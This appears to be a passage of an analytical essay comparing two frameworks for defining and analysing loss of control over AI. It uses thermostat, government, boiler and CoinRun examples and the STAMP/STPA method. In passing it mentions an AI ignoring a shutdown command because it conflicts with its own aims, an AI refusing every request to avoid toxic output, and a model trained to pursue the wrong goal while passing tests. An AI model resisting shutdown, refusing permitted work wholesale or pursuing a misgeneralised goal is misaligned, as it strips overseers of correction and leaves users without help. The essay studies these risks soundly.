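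Under this definition, "loss of control" in AI means that people can no longer get what they want, whereas in most accounts it means that they can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that it can't cope, it may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system was trying to stop it.

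Some of the supporting theory is overstated. Chin and colleagues cite the good regulator theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, but Conant and Ashby proved less than that. A control loop also isn't always necessary for reliable success. For example, a boiler on a timer could keep a house warm if every winter night is about equally cold.

Their definition of alignment also depends heavily on circumstances. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. "Reach the wall" and "get the coin" were aligned in the CoinRun training levels but stopped being aligned when the researchers moved the coin. Chin and colleagues accept that alignment can change in this way, as when a closed road makes a driver's planned route useless to the company. A developer could therefore correctly find an AI model's goal to be aligned in every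 test and still have trained the model to pursue the wrong thing.

### A thermostat and a government

When a householder sets a thermostat to 20 °C, the householder is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. Chin and colleagues say that a thermostat does not set goals of its own, so the householder is in control of the temperature. Suppose the heater can keep the house up to 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is −5 °C outside, the house can just reach 20 °C. At −15 °C it reaches only 10 °C, and the householder has lost control because the heater lacks the requisite variety.

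When it is 20 °C outside, the goal is certain to be met, so the householder isn't in control of it either, even though the thermostat works perfectly. The definition treats control as a relation between a person, a goal and the circumstances, whereas an engineer who calls the thermostat a control system is describing a device.

It is less clear when a device starts to set goals. Chin and colleagues write elsewhere that a "smart" heater that burns out can no longer set goals, which implies that it could before. They don't explain how such a heater differs from a thermostat. We could describe a thermostat that learns a household's habits as setting hourly goals, or as pursuing one goal that its designers set. Chin and colleagues accept that the line between entity and system is not always clear.

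The overlap is more obvious in a government. When the United States decided to put a man on the Moon, up to 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and the government that set the goal was also part of the system that achieved it.

Governments can fail in ways that a thermostat can't. A deadlocked parliament may be unable to set goals even though every department still works. A government also largely inherits its departments from earlier generations, and officials and lobby groups have their own aims, whereas a heater has none. The other two requirements apply to both governments and thermostats. A party that relies on an old opinion poll has a sensing problem, like a thermostat with a slow thermometer. Elections every few years may also be too infrequent to keep up with public opinion.

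Chin and colleagues describe an entity in control as one that sets only goals it can reliably achieve. This has the awkward consequence that an entity can gain control by lowering or abandoning its goals. On the night when the house can't get above 10 °C, the householder could regain control by turning the dial down to 10. In the same way, a government that gave up on every difficult problem would be more fully in control than one that tried to solve them and sometimes failed.

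They can reply that lower goals must serve higher ones, and a house at 10 °C may not serve the goal of staying healthy. They also count replacing productive goals with worse ones as a failure, citing recommender systems that radicalise people. This is a good reply as long as the higher goals stay the same. If people's ideals change too, we need another standard to decide whether they have lost control or changed their minds, and the definition doesn't provide one.

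### Judging success at a vague goal

Chin and colleagues allow goals to be vague or even unstated. An artist may want to make something good, and a mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which one. Mathematicians never formally adopted discovering mathematical truths as the goal of their field, but an observer can infer it from what they do.

We can sometimes judge success at an abstract goal. A field that proved nothing new for ten years would clearly have failed, as would a government that promised a secure country and was then invaded. But if the government puts cameras on every street and burglaries fall by a third, some citizens will call the country more secure and others will say the cameras make them feel less safe. Until someone decides what "secure" includes, we can't say whether the government achieved its goal, let alone whether it did so reliably.

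Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This is reasonable for an engineer who promises that a machine will work 95% of the time, but less reassuring when a government assesses its own performance, because the government can choose a lenient standard after seeing the results.

One of their own examples uses a weaker standard than their definition. They suggest that Google DeepMind can be said to be in control because it is making meaningful progress towards artificial general intelligence, but the definition requires reliable achievement, not just progress. They also note that people disagree about what artificial general intelligence means. People who define it differently may disagree about whether a new system is progress at all.

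When a system's goal is unstated, we also risk choosing one that fits whatever it does. We could say that the deadlocked parliament wants to leave the law unchanged and conclude that it is completely in control, just as we could write a reward function that gives a householder a point for every action she takes. To avoid this, we can infer the goal from one set of decisions and test it on others.

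Even a clear goal can be hard to check. Chin and colleagues imagine a company that pays drivers a bonus for deliveries and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it at the address. A driver can scan every parcel and keep them all. The company's figures would show every parcel as delivered, and it would find out that it had lost control of its deliveries only when customers complained.

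### Limits in place of targets

Safety engineers often begin with what must not happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies such a method to AI. STAMP is a theory of accidents that treats safety as keeping a system within limits, called safety constraints. STPA is the procedure for finding how the system might exceed those limits.

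We can apply the procedure's four steps to a gas boiler in an office. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as carbon monoxide in the air. Second, the analyst draws the control structure: a gas sensor, a caretaker and a valve that shuts off the boiler. Third, the analyst lists the unsafe control actions. The caretaker might fail to close the valve, close it on a freezing night when the air is clean, close it too late, or reopen it before the gas has cleared. Fourth, the analyst looks for reasons these might happen, such as a broken sensor or a caretaker who has stopped believing the alarm. Barrett and colleagues think timing errors may be especially hard to prevent with AI, because it can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

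In this analysis, nobody has to define comfort. People who disagree about the best temperature can still agree that there should be no carbon monoxide. A constraint also suits Perrier's toxicity limit better than a target does, because a score of zero satisfies the constraint. The method can find hazards that arise from how parts interact, even when every part works as intended.

A constraint is still a target in the broad sense, but it doesn't specify what the system is for. A boiler that never runs produces no carbon monoxide, and an AI model that refuses every request never gives a toxic answer. Barrett and colleagues apply their method to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to find bomb threats in online conversations. If the only constraint were that the AI must not miss a threat, the AI could meet it by flagging every conversation. The agency would need a second constraint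 to limit false alarms, and to set that limit it would have to decide how many more false alarms it would accept to detect one more threat.

Barrett and colleagues say that their framework isn't meant to solve alignment, but they include misaligned goals among the causes of accidents, for example when an AI ignores a shutdown command because it conflicts with the AI's own aims. They also warn that safety constraints may be missing, out of date or too vague to apply, and that governments and companies may not agree on them. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. People's disagreements about what to prevent can therefore be as hard to settle as those about what to achieve, although they are probably less common when the harm is as clear as carbon monoxide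 poisoning.
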